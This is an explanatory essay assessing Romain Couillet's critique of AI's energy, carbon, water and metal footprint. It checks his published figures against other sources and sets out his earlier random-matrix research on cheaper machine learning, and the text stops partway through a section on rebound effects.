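# Romain Couillet's critique of the energy and material footprint of AI and digital technology

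## Who is Romain Couillet, and why did he leave machine learning theory?

Romain Couillet is a French mathematician and a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes. For about a decade he worked on the mathematics behind wireless networks and machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. He gave up that research in 2021. He now argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and the digital industry around it use more energy and metal than societies can keep supplying, and that societies should start to wind them down. His argument combines a claim about quantities, which can be checked against published measurements, with a judgement about what technology is for. His career is relevant to both, because in his last technical papers he tried to make machine learning run more efficiently.

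From 2007 to 2010, Couillet worked on the 4G standard LTE-Advanced as an engineer at ST-Ericsson, a maker of mobile-phone chips, while preparing a doctorate at the engineering school Supélec. He then taught at the school, later renamed CentraleSupélec, and became a full professor there in 2016. His homepage gives both 2020 and September 2021 as the date he left, but he had held research chairs in Grenoble since 2018. The best known, "LargeDATA", on learning from very large data sets, began in June 2019 at MIAI, the university's AI institute. France's national research centre, the CNRS, gave him its Bronze Medal for young researchers in 2013. In October 2021 the engineering societies IEEE and SEE awarded him the Glavieux prize for his work on random matrices in machine learning, a subject he was then abandoning.

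### What random matrix theory says about large data sets

Suppose someone has n unlabelled photographs of cats and dogs, each stored as a list of p numbers. Spectral clustering, a standard way to sort them, compares every pair of photographs and records the results in an n-by-n similarity matrix. It then computes the matrix's leading eigenvector, a list of n scores, one per photograph, that best reproduces the overall pattern of similarities. Photographs with positive scores go into one pile and those with negative scores into the other. Principal component analysis, a common way of summarising data in a few dimensions, relies on the same computation.

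Textbook statistics assumes that n is far larger than p, so that random errors average out. Random matrix theory covers the case where both are large and of similar size. The errors then don't average out, but their combined effect is predictable. An eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one eigenvector accounts for, and the eigenvalues of a matrix of pure noise fill a band whose edges can be calculated exactly. If the photographs fall into two groups that differ by more than a certain threshold, one eigenvalue separates from the band, and the error rate of the sorting can be calculated before anyone runs the program. Below that threshold, the leading eigenvector holds no information about the groups, so the sorting is no better than chance.

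Tiomoko Ali, Liao and Couillet (2021) point out in *Random Matrices in Service of ML Footprint* that in high dimensions, all data points are nearly the same distance apart, regardless of group. Comparing two photographs therefore reveals almost nothing about whether they belong to the same group. The groups show up only as a weak pattern across millions of comparisons, which suggests that one could discard most of the comparisons.

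### Deleting most of the data

Couillet, Chatelain and Le Bihan (2021), in *Two-way kernel matrix puncturing*, worked out how far this can go. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the p-by-n table of data and keep each entry with probability s, setting the others to zero.
2. Compute similarities between the thinned-out photographs.
3. Keep each similarity with probability b. In practice the program never computes the ones it drops.
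4. Extract the leading eigenvector from what remains and sort by sign as before.

When s and b are both small, the quality of the result depends on one number, s²b × n/p. The s is squared because a measurement contributes to a comparison only if it survived in both photographs. Doubling the number of photographs makes up for halving b. The signal strength is the squared distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them, and it must exceed a threshold of 1/√(s²b × n/p). If r is the ratio of signal to threshold, the error rate for two equal groups is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √(r² − 1). That is 50% at r = 1, about 4% at r = 2 and about 0.2% at r = 3, so accuracy improves quickly once the signal exceeds the threshold.

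The trade-off is even better when photographs greatly outnumber measurements, because b can fall a long way with almost no loss before performance suddenly collapses. Couillet and his co-authors saw this pattern on computer-generated images of tabby cats and collies. With 2,500 images, performance collapsed when they kept about 5% of the similarities, and with 10,000 images, when they kept about 1.5%.

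The savings on paper are enormous. In one test on the cats and collies they kept 1% of the data entries and 20% of the similarities, and the error rate went from 0.4% to 1.1%. By their own cost formula, that run needs one fifty-thousandth of the multiplications. (The error nearly tripled, so "virtually no loss" is a little generous, though 1.1% is still low.)

But these figures are counts of multiplications, and fewer multiplications do not always mean a shorter running time. Ordinary software loads a block of data into fast memory and does all the comparisons within the block at once. Random deletion leaves no blocks, so the processor has to keep fetching pairs of vectors from slower memory. Couillet and colleagues admit that in practice the saving in multiplications did not make up for this, and that existing software for sparse matrices would need a thorough redesign to achieve the computing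 gain. They also note that the theory fails if the fraction kept is too small relative to the size of the data, and they describe the work as theoretical groundwork, not a ready-to-use method. The work concerns clustering and principal component analysis. The deep neural networks behind today's AI, which stack many layers of adjustable weights, are a much harder case.

### Weights with only three values

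The paper by Tiomoko Ali and colleagues is closer to neural networks. It deals with "random features", a method that multiplies the data by a matrix of random weights, passes the results through a nonlinear function, and trains a simple model on the output. This is the same as a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random values.

Their main theorem is that, in the limit of large data sets, any distribution of random weights with mean zero and variance one leads to the same similarity matrix. The nonlinear function affects this matrix through a few averages, only two of which affect how well the classes separate. To reduce computation, they therefore use weights of −1, 0 or 1 (up to a common scaling factor) and replace the usual sines and cosines with a step function whose outputs are −1, 0 and 1. They set the positions of the two steps so that the two averages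 match those of the function being replaced. Computing the features then takes only additions.

On a data set of 418,000 training examples, they matched or beat the accuracy of rival compression methods with 8 to 32 times less memory. On handwritten sevens and nines, they could set 90% of the weights to zero with virtually no loss, and in this case the running time did fall. The memory figures assume one bit per output, but each output can take three values, which a plain encoding stores in two bits. Using two bits would halve the memory advantage, though it would still be large.

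The proof covers data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, but Couillet and his co-authors conjecture that the result extends much further, and their experiments on real data support this. The result applies to random weights, whereas a language model's abilities come from trained weights. This is a bigger restriction for anyone hoping to shrink a chatbot's footprint. The researchers presented both papers as first steps towards handling massive data on "desktop computers instead of relying on energy consuming giant servers".

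### The decision of 2021

Couillet writes on his homepage that he decided in 2021 "to stop working in applied mathematics" and to devote himself to "redesigning research and teaching in preparation of the upcoming post-industrial era". His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, uses softer wording, describing him as "redesigning research in applied mathematics and computer science". Both list low-tech (simple, repairable technology) and the "ecology of dismantlement" among his new subjects. The homepage wording better fits his later writing, which is about giving up digital tools and contains no new theorems. He did, however, keep his post in a computer science laboratory.

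Neither page gives his reasons. They are in a short French paper of the same year by Couillet, Amblard and Trystram, *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial?*, whose subtitle asks whether all AI research should stop at once. The social critic Ivan Illich called a tool "convivial" if it extends people's control over their surroundings without creating dependence or inequality, and his model case was the bicycle. Couillet and his coauthors begin with AI's carbon emissions, which were growing faster than those of the digital sector as a whole in a decade when total emissions had to fall every year. They add that research itself is not convivial, because it gives knowledge to small groups of specialists and leaves everyone else dependent on them. They also say that many AI researchers privately feel the contradiction between their daily work and the state of the climate.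 As a precedent, they cite Alexandre Grothendieck, a Fields Medal winner who renounced scientific research in the early 1970s as empty and dangerous.

Their answer in 2021 was fairly moderate. They found it hard to justify further work on deep neural networks and the hardware that runs them, but they wanted to keep already trained networks that work on light equipment. Research could turn to simple, well-understood methods that run on a laptop. Couillet had already been pursuing methods that need little computation and run on ordinary computers in his last two technical papers, so this position doesn't explain why he left the field. Most likely, he had stopped believing that efficiency would reduce the total footprint. His later co-written papers invoke the rebound effect, in which increased use cancels out the savings from greater efficiency.

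The 2021 argument that little is lost by stopping relied partly on the view that neural networks were confined to a few narrow tasks, such as vision, games and some language processing, and that their progress was stalling. AI systems have since gone far beyond those tasks. This weakens the argument, but doesn't affect whether the carbon figures were right.

### What he has written since

In 2022 Couillet took the argument to his former colleagues in a magazine for signal-processing engineers, in an article written with Trystram and Ménissier. *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg* contrasts AI's rising energy demand with the need to use less energy overall. The three also complain that deep learning has gained a "radical monopoly" (Illich's term) over whole scientific fields, as funding calls, conferences and job offers all moved towards it.

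His columns for the Grenoble newspaper *Le Postillon* are satirical, and their figures should be read with caution. In *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l’INRIA* he mocks the start-up programme of INRIA, the national computing research institute, which his papers list among his affiliations. He puts the failure rate of its start-ups at 85%, but this includes 16 companies that publish no accounts. Of the 74 companies he counts, 47 (64%) had closed, gone into receivership or proved unviable. Another column, *Le cancer de l’intelligence artificielle*, attacks university projects for "socially acceptable" robots.

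Couillet still publishes academic work, mostly with the doctoral researcher Valentin Girard and the design scientist Maud Rio. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) argues that digital technology makes supply chains and institutions more complex, and that this complexity makes it very hard for individuals to go back on their own. *A Protocol to Address Ecological Redirection for Digital Practices in Organizations* (2025), which he wrote with Girard, Rio and Martin, proposes a procedure for schools, companies and other bodies that want to give up some of their digital tools. They had not yet tested the procedure when they published the paper.

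His tone has hardened. In June 2026, after the university refused to let his doctoral student Achille Baucher defend a thesis attacking digital technology, Couillet (2026) called in *Lisez la thèse !* for the closure of semiconductor factories and data centres. In a companion essay, *Science sans Bon Sens n'est que mort assurée*, he doubts that academic estimates of an email's CO2 emissions will ever change what researchers do. Readers who want to test his case against data will therefore find figures mainly in the 2021 paper and the co-written work, where he still uses them to support his argument.

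### Units and terms

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for industries or countries, is a billion kWh. Equipment that draws 114 megawatts continuously uses about 1 TWh in a year.

CO2 equivalent expresses the combined warming effect of different greenhouse gases as a mass of carbon dioxide. Over a century, a tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Converting kWh into CO2 equivalent requires knowing the source of the electricity, because a coal plant emits much more per kWh than a nuclear reactor.

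Couillet and colleagues put the training of one of the largest networks of 2020 at 1.3 million kWh and 500 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Training is the computation that builds an AI model, and it happens once per model. The figures exclude inference, the computation each time someone uses the model, whose energy use and emissions grow with the number of users.

The operational footprint is the energy, emissions and water that equipment causes while it runs. The embodied footprint covers mining, manufacture, transport and disposal, as well as the materials used. Estimates that count only one can differ widely from estimates that count both. Girard and colleagues cite a range of 2.1% to 3.9% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions for the digital sector, of which AI is only one part. That range includes both footprints, for devices and networks as well as data centres.

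## Do Couillet's energy and carbon figures hold up?

Couillet, Amblard and Trystram used three rates in their argument in a 2021 paper. The world's emissions must fall by 5% to 7% a year to keep warming below 2°C. The digital sector's emissions grow by 6% to 9% a year, and AI's grow faster. Couillet and his colleagues conclude that AI does the environment far more harm than good.

If total emissions fall by 5% a year while digital emissions rise by 6%, the digital share grows by a factor of 1.06/0.95 each year and triples in ten years. With a 7% fall and a 9% rise, it grows almost fivefold. A sector that starts at 3.5% of world emissions would therefore produce about 10% to 17% of them after ten years.

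The digital sector's growing share of emissions doesn't by itself break the climate target, which applies to total emissions. Everything outside the sector would have to cut its emissions over the decade by 44% instead of 40% in the slower case, and by 58% instead of 52% in the faster one. That is a real burden, but a society could choose to accept it for something it valued enough. So the argument needs a judgement about what AI is worth, in addition to the growth rates.

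### The climate target

The 5% to 7% a year is about right. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that keeping the breach as small as possible would take cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. The 45% cut works out at 5.8% a year over ten years, with most of it after 2030. For 2°C, the limit that Couillet and his co-authors name, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives a cut of 35% from 2019 levels by 2035. That is between 4% and 5% a year from now, so their range is a little high for that limit.

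Actual emissions have instead grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025.

### The digital sector's growth

The 6% to 9% is much shakier. Couillet and his co-authors cite one report for it, *Lean ICT* (2019) by The Shift Project, a Paris think tank on the energy transition. In that report, the sector's energy use grows by 9% a year between 2015 and 2020, and its emissions by about 8%. The 6% probably comes from the think tank's update, *Environmental impacts of digital technology* (Ferreboeuf, Efoui-Hess and Verne, 2021), which revised the 9% downwards. If so, the range combines an old estimate with its replacement, and its upper end was already out of date.

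Neither number comes from measurement. The Shift Project acknowledges that no measured worldwide figures exist. It put newer traffic figures from the network company Cisco into a 2015 model by the researchers Andrae and Edler, which calculates energy use from data traffic, the number of devices and assumed gains in efficiency. The resulting growth rate was just below the model's worst case of 10% a year. Andrae and Edler's central case was about 4%.

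The weak point of such a model is the link between traffic and energy. If equipment improves faster than the modeller assumes, traffic can grow rapidly with little increase in energy use, as happened in data centres during the 2010s. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, cite a finding that data centres' computing capacity grew by 550% from 2010 while their energy use grew by 6%. Couillet and his co-authors took their training figures from this paper, so they had access to this counter-evidence.

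Other estimates of the sector's emissions are lower. In *The climate impact of ICT*, Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2020) reviewed the peer-reviewed studies and found a range of 1.8% to 2.8% of world emissions. They later raised it to 2.1% to 3.9%, the range Girard and colleagues use, to allow for supply-chain emissions that the studies miss. The lowest figure is in *Frequently Asked Questions* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and matches an estimate by Jens Malmodin, of the equipment maker Ericsson, and his colleagues.

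| Estimate | Share of world emissions | Yearly growth in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| The Shift Project | 4% in 2020 (forecast) | about 8%, 2015–2020 |
| Ferreboeuf and colleagues | 3.5% in 2019 | 6% |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1.8–2.8% | not compared here |
| GSMA | 1.4% in 2020 | about 0.6%, 2010–2020 |

Some of the gap between 8% and 0.6% annual growth comes from differences in scope, since The Shift Project counts connected televisions, for example. The lower figure also comes from an industry with an interest in low figures. But the gap is too large for televisions to explain, and the data-centre record for that decade is more consistent with slower growth.

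If the lower rate is right, and digital emissions grow by 0.6% a year while the total falls by 5% to 7%, the digital share still roughly doubles in ten years. But the same is true of any sector whose emissions stay flat, including cement and farming, so the calculation no longer sets digital technology apart. By GSMA's figures, digital emissions grew by 6% over the 2010s and world emissions by 5%, so the digital share barely changed.

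### The growth of AI computation

For AI, Couillet and his co-authors give a growth rate for computation, not for carbon. They cite OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They convert this to growth of 200% a year, which is too low and weakens their own case. Doubling every 3.4 months means about 3.53 doublings a year, which is an 11.5-fold rise, or growth of about 1,050%. Growth of 200% a year is only a tripling, equivalent to doubling every 7.6 months.

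OpenAI's trend covered a handful of record-setting systems and has since slowed. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is still twice the growth the paper gave. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 1,600 times as many.

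Energy use grows more slowly than computation because newer chips do more work per kWh. At GPT-3's efficiency, Grok 4 would have needed about 2 TWh, or 1,600 times GPT-3's consumption, but the real figure was probably a few hundred times. Electrical power is a better guide to the footprint than the number of operations, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing fleet, measured by power, is tripling each year. The figure of 200% a year is a bad conversion of the 2018 trend, but it happens to describe fairly well how fast one leading company's power demand has grown.

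### One training run

The 1.3 million kWh used to train GPT-3 is the best-supported number in the paper. Patterson and colleagues calculated it from OpenAI's measurements. The training run used 10,000 chips for 14.8 days (355 hours). Each chip drew 0.33 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding system, and cooling and other overheads added 10%, for a total of about 1.29 million kWh.

Energy estimates made without measurements can be far too low or far too high. *Carbontracker* (2020) contains an earlier estimate of roughly 190,000 kWh for training GPT-3, which assumes the chips ran at their peak speed of 130 trillion operations per second. OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion, so the run took far longer and used about seven times as much energy. Patterson and colleagues found that a widely quoted estimate for a Google project that searched for better model designs was 88 times too high,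 because outsiders had misunderstood how Google ran the search.

Patterson and colleagues converted GPT-3's training energy to carbon using the American average of 0.429 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, which gave 552 tonnes. Couillet and his co-authors round this down to 500, which implies 0.38 kg per kWh. In the same sentence they price the electricity at €130,000, using French rates, so a French reader could easily assume the 500 tonnes is a French figure too. France gets most of its power from nuclear reactors and dams, and at roughly 0.05 kg per kWh the same training run would emit about 65 tonnes, an eighth as much. The American figure is still the right one for GPT-3, which was trained in Microsoft's data centres. But emissions from training depend heavily on where it happens, and location is easier to change than most other factors.

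The comparison with the life cycle of three SUVs is wrong. It implies 167 tonnes per car, and an SUV that emits 250 grams per kilometre would have to drive more than 600,000 km to emit that much. Over a more typical 250,000 km, an SUV accounts for about 70 tonnes, including 10 tonnes for manufacture. The training run therefore equals about seven SUVs, or one if it had used the French grid. Patterson and colleagues compare it with three round trips of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, and the SUV comparison probably kept the number three but replaced the jet trips with cars. This mistake also understates AI's footprint.

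Couillet dropped the SUV comparison the following year. The 2022 article, as quoted in No Tech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* (2023), equates the 500 tonnes with 500 round trips from Paris to New York. That is reasonable if each trip is for one passenger, at a tonne each. The article adds that a human brain uses about 12 kWh a month, a hundred thousand times less than the training run. This compares one month of a brain that has already learned with a model's entire training. Over twenty years, a brain uses about 2,900 kWh, which cuts the ratio to around 450. A company can also copy a trained model as often as it likes without training it again.

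These figures leave out inference, failed attempts and chip manufacturing. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80% to 90% of machine-learning work, so an argument based only on training runs would omit most of the electricity used.

### The price of halving the error

Couillet and his co-authors also write that halving a network's error rate takes about 500 (2⁹) times as much training computation. They take this figure from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), for which Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues looked at 1,058 papers to see how much computation better results had required.

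In theory the exponent should be at least four. The number of weights in a large network has to grow in proportion to its training data, and the computation needed for training is proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples, so computation rises with the square of the data. The error falls at best with the square root of the data, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples and 16 times the computation.

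In practice it was worse. The exponent of nine comes from one test, ImageNet, in which programs sort photographs into categories. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could require anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much computation. Differences in computation explained 43% of the variation in results. Thompson and colleagues found an exponent of 7.7 for answering questions about a text, using a cruder measure of computation, and around 50 for some other tasks. "About 500 times" is a fair reading of the ImageNet result, but the paper presents it as a general law of neural networks.

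Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress on ImageNet was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. At that pace, eight years of progress would replace the 500-fold increase, although they doubted that this applied fully to the best systems.

Couillet and his co-authors inferred from the rising cost that AI was reaching "saturation". That turned out to be wrong, as progress sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year.

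The 2021 argument was right that progress in AI would be expensive, but wrong to assume that the expense would stop it. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the industry has paid them. AI's continued progress makes the concern about energy more serious, because no one would have needed to restrain a technology that had stalled in 2021.

### Totals in 2025 and 2030

The latest worldwide figures don't cover the whole digital sector, only data centres. AI is their fastest-growing use, but they also store files, stream films and run ordinary business software.

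Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, the trade site Enlit World reported in April 2026, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA). In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA projects 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported. This means growth of about 15.6% a year, and AI would account for nearly 390 of the extra 515 TWh.

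So Couillet's third premise, for which the paper offered only a trend in computation, is much better supported now than it was in 2021. Data centres as a whole are growing faster than the 6% to 9% he gave for the digital sector, and AI is the main reason. (Why better chips haven't prevented this is a question about rebound effects.)

The carbon emissions are still modest next to the world total. At the American average of 0.429 kg per kWh, 485 TWh would emit about 208 million tonnes, or 0.36% of the 2025 total. The projected growth would add about 220 million tonnes a year by 2030, offsetting about 2% of the cut that UNEP's pathway requires by then. Cleaner grids would lower that figure, but it excludes the emissions from constructing the buildings and making the chips.

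In a 2019 report, The Shift Project gave a far more alarming estimate, that digital growth would cancel about 20% of the necessary emissions cuts over five years. But it compared the total extra digital emissions over those five years with the fall in yearly world emissions. Using yearly levels for both gives well under 10%, even with the think tank's own high growth rate.

### One line of code

In his 2026 column *Le grand remplacement des profs*, Couillet describes a student who starts typing the name of a function that returns the number of days in each month. An AI tool in the editor supplies the whole program before the student has finished the name. Couillet writes that this saved two or three minutes of work, but set a few hundred processors running and released a dose of CO2 "aussi inutile que mortelle" (as useless as it is deadly).

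The nearest published measurement is for a chatbot, Google's Gemini. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. The energy figure includes idle machines and cooling but not training. Google lowers the carbon figure to account for the clean power it buys. At the American grid average it would be about 0.1 grams, roughly what a car emits in driving one metre. A short code completion probably needs less energy than a Gemini request. A laptop drawing 30 watts uses about 1.25 watt-hours in two and a half minutes, five times the energy of the Gemini request.

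The "few hundred processors" may be literally true, since large models run on many chips. But those chips serve many users at once, so each request takes a small share of their work, and it is wrong to call one completion "deadly". The column is satire, and most of it is about ChatGPT's effect on his class, where attendance fell from 20 students to 5 within a week.

Total energy use can grow fast even if each request uses very little, because it also depends on the number of requests. A billion requests a day at 0.24 watt-hours each use about 0.09 TWh a year. That is less than a five-thousandth of what data centres use, but in under a week those requests use more energy than training GPT-3 did. Tools that act without being asked, like the one in the student's editor, increase the number of requests because they run whenever someone pauses while typing.

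Yet short text requests can't account for the IEA's projected growth, since every person on Earth would have to send more than 500 a day to use the extra 390 TWh. The growth has to come mostly from heavier work, such as training, video and agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and a median text request is a poor guide to how much energy that work uses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, complain that many recent assessments of AI's effects "lack rigor", and multiplying or dismissing the energy use of a single request is a common mistake. Couillet's case would be stronger if he based it on the power stations that utilities are planning for AI instead of the student's twelve keystrokes.

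## Do metals, chip-making and rebound effects support his case?

Couillet objects to the equipment behind digital technology as well as to the electricity it uses. In the column *Captivité et broyage numériques* he recounts an interview he gave about the environmental policies of STMicroelectronics and Soitec, two semiconductor companies with neighbouring sites near Grenoble. He accuses the companies of grabbing local water, and the state inspectorate of allowing their discharges without any scientific argument. He also blames the companies for "colonialisme minier" (mining colonialism) and wars over resources further up the supply chain, but gives no figures.

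The interview request went to the mailbox of STopMicro, a local protest group, and Couillet took it on because nobody else had the energy after a weekend of demonstrations. So he is an active member or close ally of the group, and the column is best read as campaigning. STopMicro (2024) describes itself as a grassroots collective fighting the environmental damage done by local industry. Couillet also knows the industry from the inside, having worked until 2010 at ST-Ericsson, which STMicroelectronics part-owned.

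However, the plant at Crolles is an awkward target for a critic of AI, because it provides evidence about electronics in general and only indirectly about AI. According to an inspection report on the government site Géorisques, the company's products go into telecommunications, computing, consumer goods and industrial controls. The processors that train large AI models come mostly from Taiwan.

### Ore

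Electronics dominates the market for a few metals produced in tiny amounts, but uses a small share of the metals mined in bulk. The 2013 figures below come from *Introduction aux impacts environnementaux du numérique* (Marquet, Berthoud and Combaz, 2019).

| Metal | World production (tonnes) | Share used by electronics | Main digital use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 440 | 90% | Chips |
| Indium | 800 | 80% | Screens |
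| Tantalum | 1,400 | 60% | Capacitors |
| Ruthenium | 30 | 55% | Hard disks |
| Cobalt | 112,000 | 35% | Batteries |
| Tin | 296,000 | 35% | Solder |
| Lithium | 36,000 | 20% | Batteries |
| Copper | 18.7 million | 6% | Cables and equipment |

These shares are old, and the digital share of lithium and cobalt has probably fallen since, because electric cars now account for much of the demand for both. Much of the indium and cobalt also goes into phones, laptops and televisions, which people would own even without AI.

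Electronics used only 6% of copper, but that came to about 1.1 million tonnes, some 600 times the combined weight of the gallium, indium, tantalum and ruthenium it used. Copper ore now contains about 0.7% metal, against 3% in 1900, so miners had to extract around 160 million tonnes of ore to supply that copper.

It's harder to blame electronics for mining the metals it dominates, because several of them are by-products. Refiners obtain most gallium while processing aluminium ore, and most indium while processing zinc. If screen makers stopped buying indium tomorrow, the zinc mines would stay open. (The dependence works the other way too: a shortage of indium won't persuade anyone to open a zinc mine, so supply can be tight even when the metal is not geologically rare.)

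Tantalum is the exception, and it gives some support to Couillet's phrase about resource wars. Companies mine it for its own sake, much of it in central Africa. Marquet and colleagues link its production to wars in the Democratic Republic of Congo that, by the count they cite, have killed six million people. Income from mines has helped to pay armed groups there, but the wars also had political causes, including the aftermath of the Rwandan genocide, so tantalum demand didn't cause all those deaths. Most of the metal goes into capacitors, which are separate components from chips, so STMicroelectronics and Soitec are not closely connected to the mines.

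Known reserves don't show when a metal will run out, because they include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably. At the production rates of the time, they would have lasted 15 years for tin, 16 for gold, 20 for silver and 39 for copper, but new discoveries, better techniques and higher prices all extend them. The energy needed to extract copper and iron has historically fallen, despite poorer ores. This decline can't continue forever, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating a metal from its oxide, and Marquet and colleagues consider aluminium and iron production close to that minimum.

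They conclude that pollution is a more serious problem than scarcity, as it is with fossil fuels, where burning all known reserves would heat the planet by 16°C and the damage would become intolerable long before the fuel ran out. Mines, smelters and careless recyclers release arsenic, lead, mercury and solvents into soil and rivers. France leaves its deposits of some rare metals in the ground because mining them would cause pollution, but it imports the same metals. Couillet's complaint about "mining colonialism" describes that arrangement fairly well. His broader claim that societies can't keep supplying the metals has much weaker support.

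### Chips

Chip plants use a great deal of water because they rinse each wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, many times. The leaflet *De l'eau, pas des puces !* (2024) by STopMicro gives 1,700 litres per wafer. Official figures suggest this is, if anything, low. Jennifer D. (2026), in *STMicroelectronics à Crolles*, checked the public claims about the plant against inspection reports and permits. The older production line, which makes wafers 200 mm across, used 8.33 litres per square centimetre in 2025, standardised to 20 rounds of patterning. Each wafer has an area of 314 square centimetres, so it needs about 2,600 litres.

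When inspectors visited in April 2026, the operator declared that the whole site used 5.28 million cubic metres of drinking water a year. This was 96% of the permitted maximum of 5.53 million and about 3.4% of what the city of Paris uses. CNDP's *Synthèse pour les décideurs et le public* (2024) summarises the public consultation on doubling production of larger, 300 mm wafers. It reports that the plant used 4.5 million cubic metres in 2022 and that the company expected to need 7 million eventually. The regional environmental authority, MRAe (2024), listed current and planned water use among the project's main issues. In March 2025 the prefecture approved the doubling but set the limit at 5.53 million.

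In its leaflet, STopMicro predicted 21,500 cubic metres a day, or 7.8 million a year, and called this a 190% increase on 2021. That would put the 2021 figure at only 2.7 million, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 figure of 4.5 million. The forecast was probably 190% *of* the 2021 level, a rise of 90%.

Whether this is "grabbing" is debatable, since the company has permission to take the water. Its permit allows up to 800 cubic metres an hour, and CNDP reports that Grenoble had offered the surrounding district a maximum of 1,200, so one factory can use two thirds of that supply at peak times. During the 2026 drought, STopMicro demonstrated outside the prefecture and three members of parliament wrote to the prefect.

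Most of the water returns to the river Isère after treatment, so its contents matter as much as its volume. In late 2023, tests found about 6 grams a day of PFAS, a family of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time. The final regional table, dated October 2025, gives a maximum of 7.16 grams a day at the plant's downstream outlet, or about 2.6 kg a year if that rate never dropped. A broader test for fluorinated organic compounds found 155 grams a day, 22 times as much. The inspectorate calls that test exploratory, but the gap suggests the standard list of PFAS may miss most of what the plant releases. STopMicro ranked the plant third among the region's PFAS emitters, using provisional results that covered 22% of the planned analyses. Jennifer D. rightly treats the ranking as the group's own reading of early data.

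Couillet's remark that the inspectorate permits discharges without scientific argument is too sweeping. The Préfecture de l'Isère's *Prescriptions techniques applicables à la société STMicroelectronics France* (2025) run to 82 pages, and inspectors check compliance with them. They found that the older line's 8.33 litres exceeded its limit of 6.5. The company replied that it planned no action because the line would close at the end of 2027. Couillet would have a stronger argument if he pointed out that an operator can exceed a limit and simply wait for the line to close.

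### Servers and waste

Whether operation or manufacturing has the larger footprint depends on the environmental impact being measured. *Introduction aux impacts environnementaux du numérique, focus sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Gangloff, 2026) summarises an official assessment of digital technology in France. The assessment found that running data centres contributes at least as much to climate change as making their equipment, even with France's low-carbon electricity, but that manufacturing accounts for all of the mineral depletion.

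*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split for one AI processor, the Nvidia A100. The study analysed the chip's materials and followed its effects from mine to disposal. For the training of the language model BLOOM, using the chips caused about 96% of the climate impact, while manufacturing them caused 85% of the depletion of metals and minerals and 99% of the toxic effects linked to cancer. Switching a data centre to wind power would remove most of its carbon emissions but do little to reduce the metal depletion or toxic effects, so carbon figures alone understate Couillet's case.

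In 2025 the French developer Mistral AI published an assessment of its model Mistral Large 2. Training the model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 37 times the figure for training GPT-3 alone. This also consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water, about a twentieth of what the Crolles plant withdraws in a year, and depleted mineral resources equivalent to 660 kg of antimony. Antimony is a common unit for comparing materials, each weighted by how fast the world is extracting it relative to what remains, much as CO2 equivalent weights gases by their warming effect. The figure therefore measures scarcity and doesn't cover poisoned rivers or working conditions around a mine, which are the better-founded part of the complaint about metals.

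Gangloff cites an IEA estimate that the world's data centres consumed 560 billion litres of water in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their equipment. That is 3.6 times what Paris uses, and the agency expects it to double by 2030. Where the water is drawn matters more than the world total, since many data centres use drinking water in places already short of it.

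AI processors last three to five years. Gangloff cites a projection that AI will add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. The world threw away about 62 million tonnes in 2022, according to the UN's Global E-waste Monitor, so even if all 5 million tonnes came in one year, they would add only 8%. Phones, appliances and televisions make up far more of the total. But recycling is poor. In 2019, Marquet and colleagues put the share of electronic waste reaching identified recycling channels at 20% worldwide and 50% in France. Recyclers recover mainly the most valuable metals.

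Keeping a processor for six years instead of four would cut the metal needed per year of service by a third, but older chips use more electricity per task than newer ones. The longer life is usually worth it on a clean grid but may not be on a coal-heavy one.

### How to measure rebound

More efficient chips and models could in principle reduce all these burdens. Couillet had worked on such methods himself, and the rebound effect is the main reason to doubt that they will help. The standard formula is:

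rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

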